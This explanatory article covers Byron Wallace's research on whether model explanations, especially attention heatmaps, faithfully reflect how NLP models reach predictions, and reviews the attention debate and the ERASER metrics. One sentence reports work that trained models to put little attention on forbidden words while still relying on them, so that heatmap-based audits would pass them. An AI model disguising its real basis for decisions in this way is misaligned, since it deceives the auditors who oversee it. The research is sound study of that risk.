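# Byron Wallace on faithfulness as the standard for model explanations

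## What Wallace means by a faithful explanation

Byron Wallace is a computer scientist at Northeastern University who works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with text, and applies it mostly to medicine. Part of his research concerns explanations of model predictions, which are the highlighted words, scores or sentences meant to show users why a model produced an output. Wallace and his co-authors hold that such explanations must be true of the model and must be tested for this. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects the information the model used to reach its output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

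Wallace earned his doctorate at Tufts University in 2012 and worked at Brown and the University of Texas at Austin before joining Northeastern, according to the speaker biography for Georgia Tech's *ML@GT Virtual Seminar* (2020). Much of his applied work deals with reports of clinical trials. By the time of his *What Does the Evidence Say?* (2019), about 100 appeared every day, far more than physicians can read. His group's software, RobotReviewer, sorts trial reports by "risk of bias", meaning the chance that a flaw such as poor randomization distorted the result. People who judge this by hand usually copy out the sentence that supports their judgement so that others can check it. A physician will want the same from a model, but can't check the model's judgement by reading a sentence that had nothing to do with it.

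Unfaithful explanations are riskier when models use patient records. In Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, Wallace's doctoral student Hiba Ahsan points to earlier findings that Black patients are less likely to receive pain medication than white patients with similar pain, and warns that a model could repeat the pattern. If it did, and its explanation mentioned only symptoms, a clinician reading the explanation would have no reason to object. Wallace says in the article that for LLMs to be used safely in health care, "we probably need to improve the methods that we have for interpreting them". On his website, he lists interpretability among the problems that working in health "naturally motivates".

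Wallace states his view most fully in papers he wrote with students and colleagues, so it belongs to them jointly. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gives an early version. Researchers had been highlighting the words to which a model assigned large weights and presenting them as the reason for its output. Jain and Wallace pointed out that this assumes the highlighted words were responsible, which nobody, as far as they knew, had formally checked. They warned against building "just-so stories" on such highlights.

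Wallace's talks contain less argument but are similar in tone. The title of the Georgia Tech seminar included the phrase "(attempt to) explain", in reference to predictions. A later talk at the machine-learning conference ICML was titled *What (if anything) can interpretability do for healthcare?* According to its abstract, it is unclear whether newer methods offer usable insights in realistic medical tasks. The clearest report of Wallace drawing the distinction in person is second-hand. Balajiee (2020), a doctoral student who attended the Georgia Tech seminar, noted that he distinguished rationales that make sense to a human from rationales that are faithful to the model.

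### One film review, four cases

An invented example shows how an explanation can have one property without the other. A classifier labels film reviews positive or negative. Most reviews containing the word "sequel" in its training data happened to be negative, so it learned to answer "negative" whenever "sequel" appears. Given the review "This sequel runs for two hours and has a dull plot", it correctly answers "negative". The software highlights "dull plot" next to the answer, although the classifier relied on the word "sequel".

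Most readers would accept that highlight at once, but it misrepresents the classifier, which would have given the same answer if the plot had been brilliant. The table compares this case with three others. The last row uses a second classifier that does respond to complaints about plots.

| What the classifier used | What the software highlights | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sequel" | "dull plot" | no | yes |
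| "sequel" | "sequel" | yes | no |
| "sequel" | "runs for" | no | no |
| "dull plot" | "dull plot" | yes | yes |

The first and last rows show the same review, label and highlight on the screen, so inspecting the highlight can't distinguish the two classifiers. An experiment can. Replacing "sequel" with "film" removes the first classifier's basis for predicting "negative" but leaves the second classifier's prediction unchanged. This is why Wallace and his co-authors ask for evidence beyond the explanation.

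The second row is arguably the most useful of the four, even though it looks like a failure, because a developer who sees "sequel" highlighted learns that the classifier is broken. Wallace has also presented explanations as a debugging tool, in a 2022 talk on "methods to aid model debugging" in the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *Responsible DS + AI Speaker Series*. For debugging, a highlight that makes the model's reasons look better than they are is worse than no highlight. The same goes for decisions about people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge will act on it.

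Being plausible is also different from being easy to understand. A faithful account of how a model works might be a page of numbers that no clinician can use. For this reason, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Wallace co-wrote, treats understandability as independent of faithfulness.

Wallace also uses "faithful" in a second sense, common in work on text generation. In the abstract for another talk, MIT CSAIL's *Helping physicians make sense of medical evidence with Large Language Models*, he asks that outputs be "faithful to source material", meaning that a summary of a patient's record should not contradict or add to the record. A model could meet that standard and still give a false account of why it recommended a drug.

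### What can serve as an explanation

Wallace's papers apply the standard to several different things. One is *attention weights*, which come from inside the model. Many text models turn each word into a list of numbers and combine the lists into one, and the attention weights set how much each list contributes. The weights are positive and add up to one, so it is easy to colour the words by weight and read the result as a ranking of reasons.

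A *feature importance score* also attaches a number to each word, but it comes from probing the model. One method deletes a word and measures how much the output changes. Another uses the gradient, which measures how sharply the output would respond to a very small change in that word's representation. For the shortcut classifier above, deleting "sequel" would give a large score, while deleting "dull" would give a score near zero.

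A *rationale*, in the sense of an extracted snippet, is a piece of the input offered as the reason for an output. The word can mislead because it covers both the sentence a human annotator marked as supporting a label and the sentence a model picked out. A human's rationale is evidence about what a good reader would use, but it doesn't show whether the model used it.

Finally, a language model can write out a reason in ordinary prose. Explanations of this kind are the most likely to be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a separate component learns to write explanations by imitating ones that people wrote. This training rewards text that resembles a good human reason, whether or not it matches what the classifier did. Wallace's recent work with language models studies such written reasons and also looks for influences inside the model that they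 may omit. For example, Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, searched a model's internal representations for associations with patients' race.

The definition needs a small adjustment for work on model internals, because explanations there are about parts of the model instead of words in the input. Orgad and colleagues call the adjusted version mechanistic faithfulness. If the explanation is that certain components carry out a computation, then intervening on those components should change that computation in the predicted way and leave unrelated behaviour alone. This test follows the same logic as replacing "sequel" with "film".

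### Where the terms come from, and how faithful is faithful enough

All of this vocabulary comes from other researchers. Jain and Wallace took "transparency" from Zachary Lipton's 2016 paper *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, and cited Ross and colleagues (2017) for the use of "faithful" to describe an explanation that indicates why a model made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg credit the contrast between plausible and faithful to Herman (2017) and to Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), and trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" to Harrington and colleagues (1985). They also list a dozen or so near-synonyms, including fidelity, trustworthiness and descriptive accuracy, and complain that many authors never state which property they are measuring.

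They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's "true reasoning process", which is slightly more demanding than whether it "reflects the information the model used". Two models might use the same words but combine them differently, so an explanation could name the right words without showing how the model combined them. Highlighted text can usually meet only the weaker definition, because a highlight can't show how words were combined.

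Jacovi and Goldberg draw practical rules from the distinction. People should not grade explanations for faithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Their grades measure plausibility instead. Researchers also should not score an explanation against the correct answer or a human's rationale, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes.

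Better decisions by users are weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would accurately explain the model's predictions.

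That leaves tests on the model, which rest on their own assumptions. A common one is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. The phrase "not bad" fits this assumption poorly, because each word changes the effect of the other. Jacovi and Goldberg set out the assumption because much of the literature depends on it, but they decline to endorse it.

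Jacovi and Goldberg's main proposal is to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. A method might be reliable on film reviews and poor on question answering, or reliable for only one kind of review. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs, which anyone who looks hard enough will find. If one counterexample were enough to reject a method, every method would fail, and we would have no way to choose between them.

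Jacovi and Goldberg count Jain and Wallace's paper among those that use the yes-or-no approach. That description fits the paper's title, *Attention is not Explanation*, better than its contents. The paper reports how strongly attention weights agree with other measures across whole datasets, and Jain and Wallace concede that how strong the agreement "should" be is subjective. Later work by Wallace and colleagues, including the ERASER benchmark, also reports scores. Jacovi and Goldberg left the field the harder problem of deciding what score is "faithful enough". The threshold presumably depends on the use, since a developer hunting for bugs can tolerate more error than a judge should.

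### The claim Wallace made in 2016

Three years before the attention paper, Wallace had offered an explanation of the kind he would later question. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, built a classifier for documents in which human annotators had marked the sentences supporting each label. The model first learned to estimate, for every sentence, the probability that it was such a rationale. It then represented the document as a weighted sum of its sentences,

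$$x_{\text{doc}} = \sum_j w_j\, x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the list of numbers representing sentence $j$, and $w_j$ is the estimated probability that the sentence is a rationale, for the positive or the negative label, whichever is higher. A final layer turned $x_{\text{doc}}$ into a prediction. The authors described this as a supervised form of attention: people's annotations, as well as the document labels, taught the model where to put its weight.

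The model reached 90.4% accuracy on film reviews, against 86.7% for a version that had to learn its attention weights from document labels alone, and it beat every other baseline on all five datasets. Zhang and colleagues also claimed that the model provided explanations for its classifications, because the sentences with the highest weights were "by construction" the ones that most influenced the result. They printed examples of these sentences, such as "The study was performed double blind" for a trial that the model correctly rated at low risk of bias.

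The examples are very plausible, but the argument from construction has a gap. The final layer scores the document by multiplying $x_{\text{doc}}$ by a list of learned numbers, $\theta$, so each sentence adds $w_j\,(\theta \cdot x_j)$ to the score, and the weight $w_j$ is only one factor in that product. A sentence with a weight of 0.9 and a $\theta \cdot x_j$ of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score, while one with a weight of 0.5 and a $\theta \cdot x_j$ of 2 adds 1, yet the software would display the first. Training may well make such cases rare, but Zhang and colleagues did not check this, for instance by deleting the top sentence and seeing whether the prediction changed.

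Jacovi and Goldberg later wrote that a claim of built-in interpretability is only a claim until somebody verifies it. Wallace had already conceded something similar about his own work. In a footnote to their list of papers that present attention as interpretable, Jain and Wallace wrote that they did not mean to single anyone out, since "one of the authors has himself presented (supervised) attention as providing interpretability", and cited the 2016 paper.

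## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Most of the argument over *Attention is not Explanation* is about what an attention weight applies to. Jain and Wallace mainly studied recurrent networks called BiLSTMs, which process a text word by word, once from left to right and once from right to left. At each position $t$, the network combines the two passes into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h_t$. Each pass accumulates information from the words it has processed, so the hidden state at the word "was" may contain information about every other word in the text.

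An attention layer then scores the hidden states and converts the scores into the attention weights $\alpha_t$. In question answering, the scores also depend on the question. The model averages the states using these weights and makes its prediction from the average:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t , \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha) ,$$

where $\theta$ is a learned list of numbers and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. A heatmap colours word $t$ according to $\alpha_t$. But the weight multiplies $h_t$, which may hold as much about the rest of the text as about word $t$.

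Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, there is as much reason to accept the new weights as an explanation as there was to accept the old ones.

### Two rankings of the same words

To test the first property, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared that ranking with two kinds of importance score. The first used gradients, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The second used word deletion, which they called leave-one-out.

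They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

The table gives average values, with a separate average for each class in two-class tasks. The last column is for a much simpler "averaging" model, which processes each word separately, so $h_t$ depends only on word $t$.

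| Dataset | Recurrent model: attention and gradients | Recurrent model: attention and leave-one-out | Averaging model: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge summaries) | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
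| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

On 20 Newsgroups, attention and gradients agreed on just over half the pairs. They agreed much more often in the averaging model on every dataset, which fits Jain and Wallace's guess that the disagreement arises because recurrent layers mix words together before the attention layer weighs them.

Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as ground truth, but they found that these two measures generally agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. They also worried that long texts contain many irrelevant words, whose more or less random ranking would lower the rank correlation $\tau$. They argued that such noise should have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores just as much, and it hadn't. Still, they conceded that attention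 might agree with the other measures about the few most important words.

### Moving the weights

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace left the hidden states alone, changed only the weights and recomputed the output. They first shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the output hardly changed, even when one word had held most of the weight.

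Next they searched for the most different weights that would leave the output almost unchanged. In simplified form, the search looks for weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ that solve

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \; \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \hat{\alpha}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}(\hat{\alpha})| \le \epsilon ,$$

where $\hat{\alpha}$ are the model's own weights. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of weights are, from 0 for identical sets up to about 0.69. They set the tolerance $\epsilon$ to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For a large number of texts, the search found weights close to the maximum distance from the originals.

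Their main example is a film review containing the words "what a waste of time". The model gave it a 0.01 probability of being positive, with a heavy attention weight on "waste". The search moved the attention to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Anyone shown a heatmap of the new weights would conclude that the model had reacted to "was".

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The model's score before the final step is $\sum_t \alpha_t (\theta \cdot h_t)$. Suppose the recurrent layers have spread the negative sentiment through the whole review, so that $\theta \cdot h_t$ is about $-4.6$ at every position. Any set of weights then gives a score of about $-4.6$, which $\sigma$ converts to about 0.01. In an averaging model, "waste" might have a value of $-4.6$ and "was" a value of 0. Moving all the weight from "waste" to "was" would then raise the output from 0.01 to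 0.5.

The diabetes task was an exception. When the recurrent model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search tended to find only weights similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those summaries are enough to indicate the diagnosis. But $\tau$ for these patients was only 0.38, about the same as for film reviews, so a $\tau$ near 0.4 can't by itself show that attention is uninformative. The summaries average 1,858 words, and most of the word pairs used to calculate $\tau$ probably consist of two words that don't matter.

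Jain and Wallace listed other limits. The attention layer might never have produced the weights that their search found. A prediction might have several good explanations, in which case they thought a model should highlight all of them. They had tried only a few kinds of attention, and no tasks such as translation, where the output is text.

In a follow-up, *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) ran the same tests on models that used hospital records to predict outcomes such as readmission within 30 days and death within a year. Attention improved the predictions, raising AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above one who didn't) from 0.63 to 0.71 for readmission and from 0.74 to 0.83 for death. But its agreement with gradients was as weak as before, with $\tau$ between 0.24 and 0.49.

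They also fitted a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each word one coefficient, and built replacement attention weights from the size of the coefficients. When they swapped these in, AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.69 for readmission and rose from 0.79 to 0.81 for complications of knee surgery. The largest fall, from 0.86 to 0.81, was on a task of identifying patients' conditions. Apparently the network needs some way to play down irrelevant text, and more than one way works. The logistic regression on its own performed about as well as the network with attention, and its coefficients show directly how each word affects the prediction.

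### An explanation or the explanation

Within months, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) published the best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing and focused on the experiments that changed the attention weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected first that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had replaced those weights with their own, chosen separately for each text, which doesn't show that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". An average IMDB review has 179 words, so the model reduces 179 weighted states to one number, and many sets of weights can be expected to give the same number.

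The second objection depends on what an explanation is for, as Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves acknowledged. If an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of a rival explanation doesn't undermine it, but if it is meant to show which words were responsible for the prediction, it makes sense to ask for one answer or a few closely related ones. Wallace and his co-authors want the second kind of explanation.

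Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed four tests and ran them on the two-class tasks. The first tests whether a model needs attention at all. They trained models with all the attention weights fixed to be equal and compared F1, an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on the other news dataset. They dropped both news datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". That weakens Jain and Wallace's most striking figure, since their lowest correlations were on 20 Newsgroups. But nobody could tell from a heatmap of the attention weights that the model didn't need them.

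Their second test measured how much attention varies by chance. They trained the same model from eight random starting points. The weights barely changed on SST, but on diabetes they already varied a good deal for patients without the disease. This made the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those patients less impressive.

For the third test they took the recurrent model's weights and imposed them on a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should be no help. The fourth test answered their own first objection. They trained a whole new model, the "adversary", to copy the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible, by minimizing

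$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b) ,$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original. TVD is the difference between their predictions, KL is another measure of the distance between two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the distance counts. They then gave the adversary's weights to the simple network as well. Its F1 scores were:

| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
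|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were better than the ones the simple network learned for itself, so they carry information about which words matter for the task. That isn't quite the same as faithfulness, because a word can be useful for predicting the label even if the recurrent model didn't rely on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter described this usefulness as independent of the model.

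Wiegreffe and Pinter did find adversaries, as Jain and Wallace had supposed, but judged that the earlier search had made attention look considerably easier to manipulate than it is. They took the poor scores in the last row as a sign that an adversary's weights are not an equally good explanation. The IMDB result can also support Jain and Wallace's side. That adversary classified reviews as well as the original did, with an F1 of 0.905 against 0.902, while its weights differed from the original's by an average JSD of 0.615. Yet its weights were a worse guide to useful words than no guide. Presumably its recurrent layers carried the useful information to whatever positions it attended to. A heatmap of its weights would therefore be badly misleading about which words were useful, even though the model was accurate and properly trained.

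### Why use attention at all?

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019), working independently of Jain and Wallace, used an easier test. They asked whether the weights rank the hidden states by their effect on the output, without tracing that effect back to the original words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the model's decision changed. In models that attend to whole sentences, removing the top-weighted sentence left the decision unchanged in well over 80% of documents.

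They then removed states one at a time from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention often needed fewer than a random order, but usually more than ranking by gradients. In every model that mixed words before the attention layer, the documents where gradients needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, much as in Jain and Wallace's averaging model. This test doesn't assume that a prediction has only one explanation, so the "an explanation" objection doesn't undermine it.

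Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought the debate had skipped the obvious question of why anyone should use attention rather than importance scores to explain a prediction. Most of the papers were about finding which input words mattered most to a prediction, usually to help a developer. Importance scores are designed for that purpose, and most reflect the whole path from the words to the output, whereas attention reflects one step along it. Researchers were even judging attention by its agreement with gradients, which they could have used directly with one line of code and one extra pass through the model.

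Bastings and Filippova acknowledged that importance scores have limits. Deleting words produces text unlike what the model learned from, which alone may change its output. A list of scores, one per word, also explains a complicated model only in a narrow sense. They also described work by Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who trained models to put little attention on forbidden words while still relying on them, so an auditor using heatmaps would have passed those models.

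The title *Attention is not Explanation* is too strong as a general claim. Attention did reasonably well in models that don't mix words before applying it, and in the positive diabetes predictions. The shuffling and search experiments show that many sets of weights lead the final layer to much the same prediction, but they don't show that the model's own weights misdescribe it. The case against treating a heatmap as an explanation without testing it is much stronger. In recurrent classifiers, attention ranks words quite differently from methods that measure the effect of changing them, and readers can't tell from a heatmap whether a particular model is an exception. Wiegreffe and Pinter largely agreed, writing that their results should give pause to anyone looking to attention for the one faithful account of a model, and they offered tests that others could use to check. Jain and Wallace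 later wrote the FRESH paper with both of them.

### Attention in transformers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers with a single attention step. Today's language models are transformers, which compute many sets of attention weights, one per head, in each of many layers. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads computes 1,152 sets, so no single heatmap shows all of its attention.

A large attention weight can also contribute very little to a model's output. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that on a typical prompt Llama 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the first token, which is usually just a marker for the start of the text. In another model, Gemma 7B, they examined a head that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to this marker. The numbers the head takes from the marker are so small that even a huge weight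 on it adds almost nothing, so the head has almost no effect when there is no apostrophe to respond to. Weight and contribution also differed in Wallace's 2016 classifier.

Attention in transformers is still informative if somebody works out which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, wanted to know which passages of a prompt had influenced a model's answer. Simply averaging over all the heads was unreliable. So they deleted random passages from a set of training examples, measured how the probability of the answer changed, and learned a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for head $h$ in layer $\ell$ that best predicted those changes. The score of a new passage $s$ is then

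$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s) ,$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that the head gives to the passage. These scores were about as accurate as methods that run many deletions for every new answer, and several times cheaper. The deletion tests are what make them trustworthy.

Results for raw attention are mixed. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares last-layer attention with other scores on a Llama and a Mistral model. When the test tended to keep high-scoring words and hide the rest, attention preserved the models' output better than random scores did. When it tended to hide high-scoring words, where a larger change in output is better, attention did about the same as random scores, with 0.768 against 0.779 on one model and 0.507 against 0.499 on the other.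 Gradient-based scores did well on the first model, at 0.86 to 0.89, but reached only 0.49 to 0.52 on the second. Bastings and Filippova's advice to switch to importance scores is therefore not a safe default for these models either.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention to words such as "of" and "the" by 16 to 24% in working transformers, expecting the models to make better use of earlier text. Two models showed no significant improvement, a third improved at short distances but declined at long ones, and a fourth seemed to get worse. The evidence is thin because all the models were small, the fourth result rests on two runs, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only over a distance of five tokens.

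Medical imaging has a similar problem with heatmaps. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) reports an audit of models that answer questions about chest X-rays. Each of these models failed at least one of three tests, while ordinary X-ray classifiers passed all three. Only one test bears directly on faithfulness. It covers patches of the image and measures the effect on the output. The other two compare the heatmap with regions marked on the images, including outlines drawn by radiologists, the kind of comparison that Jacovi and Goldberg advised against.

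People still offer attention as an explanation, sometimes with more care than in 2019. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case and presents the sentences with the most attention as its reasons. The model encodes each sentence separately before weighting them, so no sentence's encoding contains information from another. The researchers checked the explanations by deleting the top-weighted sentences.

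## Measuring faithfulness and building it into a model

Deleting the top-weighted sentences, as Pawar and colleagues did, tests one explanation method on one model. To compare methods, researchers need the same texts and metrics. *ERASER* (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning), by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), set out to provide both. Wallace is the last of its seven authors.

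The benchmark combines seven datasets in which people have marked the snippets that support each label. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking claims against sources and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The longest texts are the full clinical trial reports in Evidence Inference, a dataset Wallace had built with Eric Lehman, Jay DeYoung and Regina Barzilay. These reports average about 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model has to decide whether a treatment significantly raised, significantly lowered or did not significantly change an outcome compared with another treatment. The original annotators had not always marked every relevant passage, so doctors marked all of them in some of the reports.

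### Agreement with people and effect on the model

DeYoung and colleagues scored rationales for agreement with the human-marked snippets, which is a measure of plausibility, and separately for faithfulness. For faithfulness they used two formulas:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j , \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j .$$

Here $m(x)_j$ is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ given the full text $x$. The rationale is $r$, and $x \setminus r$ is the text without it. Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 on a whole review, 0.30 without the rationale and 0.85 on the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, so the model depended heavily on the rationale. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the rationale was almost enough by itself. A better rationale has higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency.

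The two scores can rank highlights differently. For example, a model might call the invented review "Not a great film, often awful" negative with a probability of 0.90. The word "awful" alone gets 0.88, and the review without it still gets 0.85, because "not a great film" is also a complaint. Highlighting "awful" gives an excellent sufficiency of 0.02 but a poor comprehensiveness of 0.05. The word "not" means little alone and gets 0.50, but without it the review begins "a great film" and the probability drops to 0.40. Highlighting "not" gives a better comprehensiveness of 0.50 but a worse sufficiency of 0.40.

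Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, the last of which checks how well importance scores predict changes in the output. They argue that a general demand for faithfulness does not specify what an explanation claims about the model, and that people have to decide this by looking at how the explanation is used. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which lists the principal reasons. They examined one bank's proposed procedure for choosing those reasons and found that the legal setting justified some of its choices but not others.

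Many methods score every word instead of choosing a snippet. For these, DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words in turn as the rationale and averaged the results. Removing 1% of a text rarely changes the model's output much, so the averages below are smaller than the figures in the worked example. LIME repeatedly alters the input, records the model's output and fits a simple model to the results. The agreement column gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every human-marked word ranks above every other word.

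| Dataset | Scores from | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | attention | 0.506 | −0.002 | −0.023 |
| | gradients | 0.016 | 0.046 | −0.138 |
| | LIME | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.128 |
| | random | 0.014 | −0.001 | −0.026 |
| Movie Reviews | attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| | gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
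| | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| | random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| e-SNLI | attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| | gradients | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| | random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On Evidence Inference, attention picks out the passages that people marked far better than the other methods do, yet deleting its top words affects the prediction no more than deleting random ones. Attention's explanations are plausible here, but the deletion result is weak evidence that they are unfaithful, because the model predicts poorly. Its F1 is 0.429 on a three-way task where another model in the same paper reached 0.708. If a model has hardly learned to use the text, deleting any part of it will make little difference, and even gradients had a comprehensiveness of only 0.046.

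The film reviews are a fairer test because the model's F1 there is 0.970. Attention again agrees best with people, while LIME has the highest comprehensiveness despite agreeing with people only slightly more than random scores do. Attention's comprehensiveness is still more than twice the random figure. On e-SNLI, where the model has to relate two sentences, LIME scores best on every measure, so one method can lead on both agreement with people and faithfulness. Across the seven datasets, attention agreed best with people on five and LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six. LIME may have an advantage on comprehensiveness, though, because it computes its scores by altering the input and comprehensiveness also tests altered inputs.

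### How far to trust the deletion scores

Both scores rely on altered text that is itself unusual, a weakness Bastings and Filippova noted in deletion methods. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey for which Wallace was the journal's action editor, raises this problem for tests that remove features. It probably affects sufficiency most, since the model may be given only a few scattered words. An e-SNLI input averages 16 tokens, and 5% of that is less than one token. This could partly explain why sufficiency is so poor on that dataset, even for LIME.

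One possible remedy is to hide words only partially. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses "soft" versions of both scores, which Zhao and Aletras proposed in 2023. Both versions randomly blank out some of the numbers that represent each word. Words with high importance scores lose fewer numbers for sufficiency and more for comprehensiveness. A partly hidden word is still an odd input, however. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) argues that no single treatment of "missing" words fully captures a model's behaviour, and that each treatment changes what the scores measure.

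Researchers also differ over which class's probability to measure. DeYoung and colleagues used the class that the model predicted, but *When Explainability Meets Privacy* and *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describe the scores in terms of the correct class. The difference matters when the model is wrong. Suppose the classifier that relies on "sequel" gives a favourable review a 0.9 probability of being negative, and deleting "sequel" lowers this to 0.2. Comprehensiveness for the predicted class is 0.7, which correctly indicates that "sequel" caused the prediction. The probability of the correct class rises from 0.1 to 0.8, so the same highlight scores −0.7 for that class. A developer using the correct-class version to look for bugs would therefore reject a highlight that shows why the model made the error.

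*Explanation Bias is a Product* applies the scores to models that had no real signal to learn and notes that few researchers have studied how the scores behave on poorly performing models. Evidence Inference is a case where models perform poorly.

DeYoung and colleagues had warned about much of this. They called their metrics a starting point and the measurement of faithfulness an open question. They released the test data publicly, partly because they didn't think the choice of metrics was settled, and they preferred the term "results board" to "leaderboard". Some later users have been less careful. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes its metrics, including these two, as "recognized in the literature as reliable and effective". The scores are popular. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, calls them widely adopted,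 and *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses averaged versions to study how removing attention layers from large language models affects explanations.

If a method does much better than random on an accurate model, as LIME does on e-SNLI, that is good evidence that it finds words the model uses. Small differences between methods are much weaker evidence, particularly if the two scores disagree.

### A classifier that sees only the snippet

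ERASER also included models that first select a snippet of the text and then classify it without seeing the rest. DeYoung and colleagues did not measure faithfulness for these models, which they considered "inherently faithful". Lei and colleagues (2016) had built such a model, but it was hard to train because its two parts had to learn together from the labels alone. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain and colleagues (2020) proposed a simpler version called FRESH. The co-authors included Wallace and his earlier critics, Wiegreffe and Pinter.

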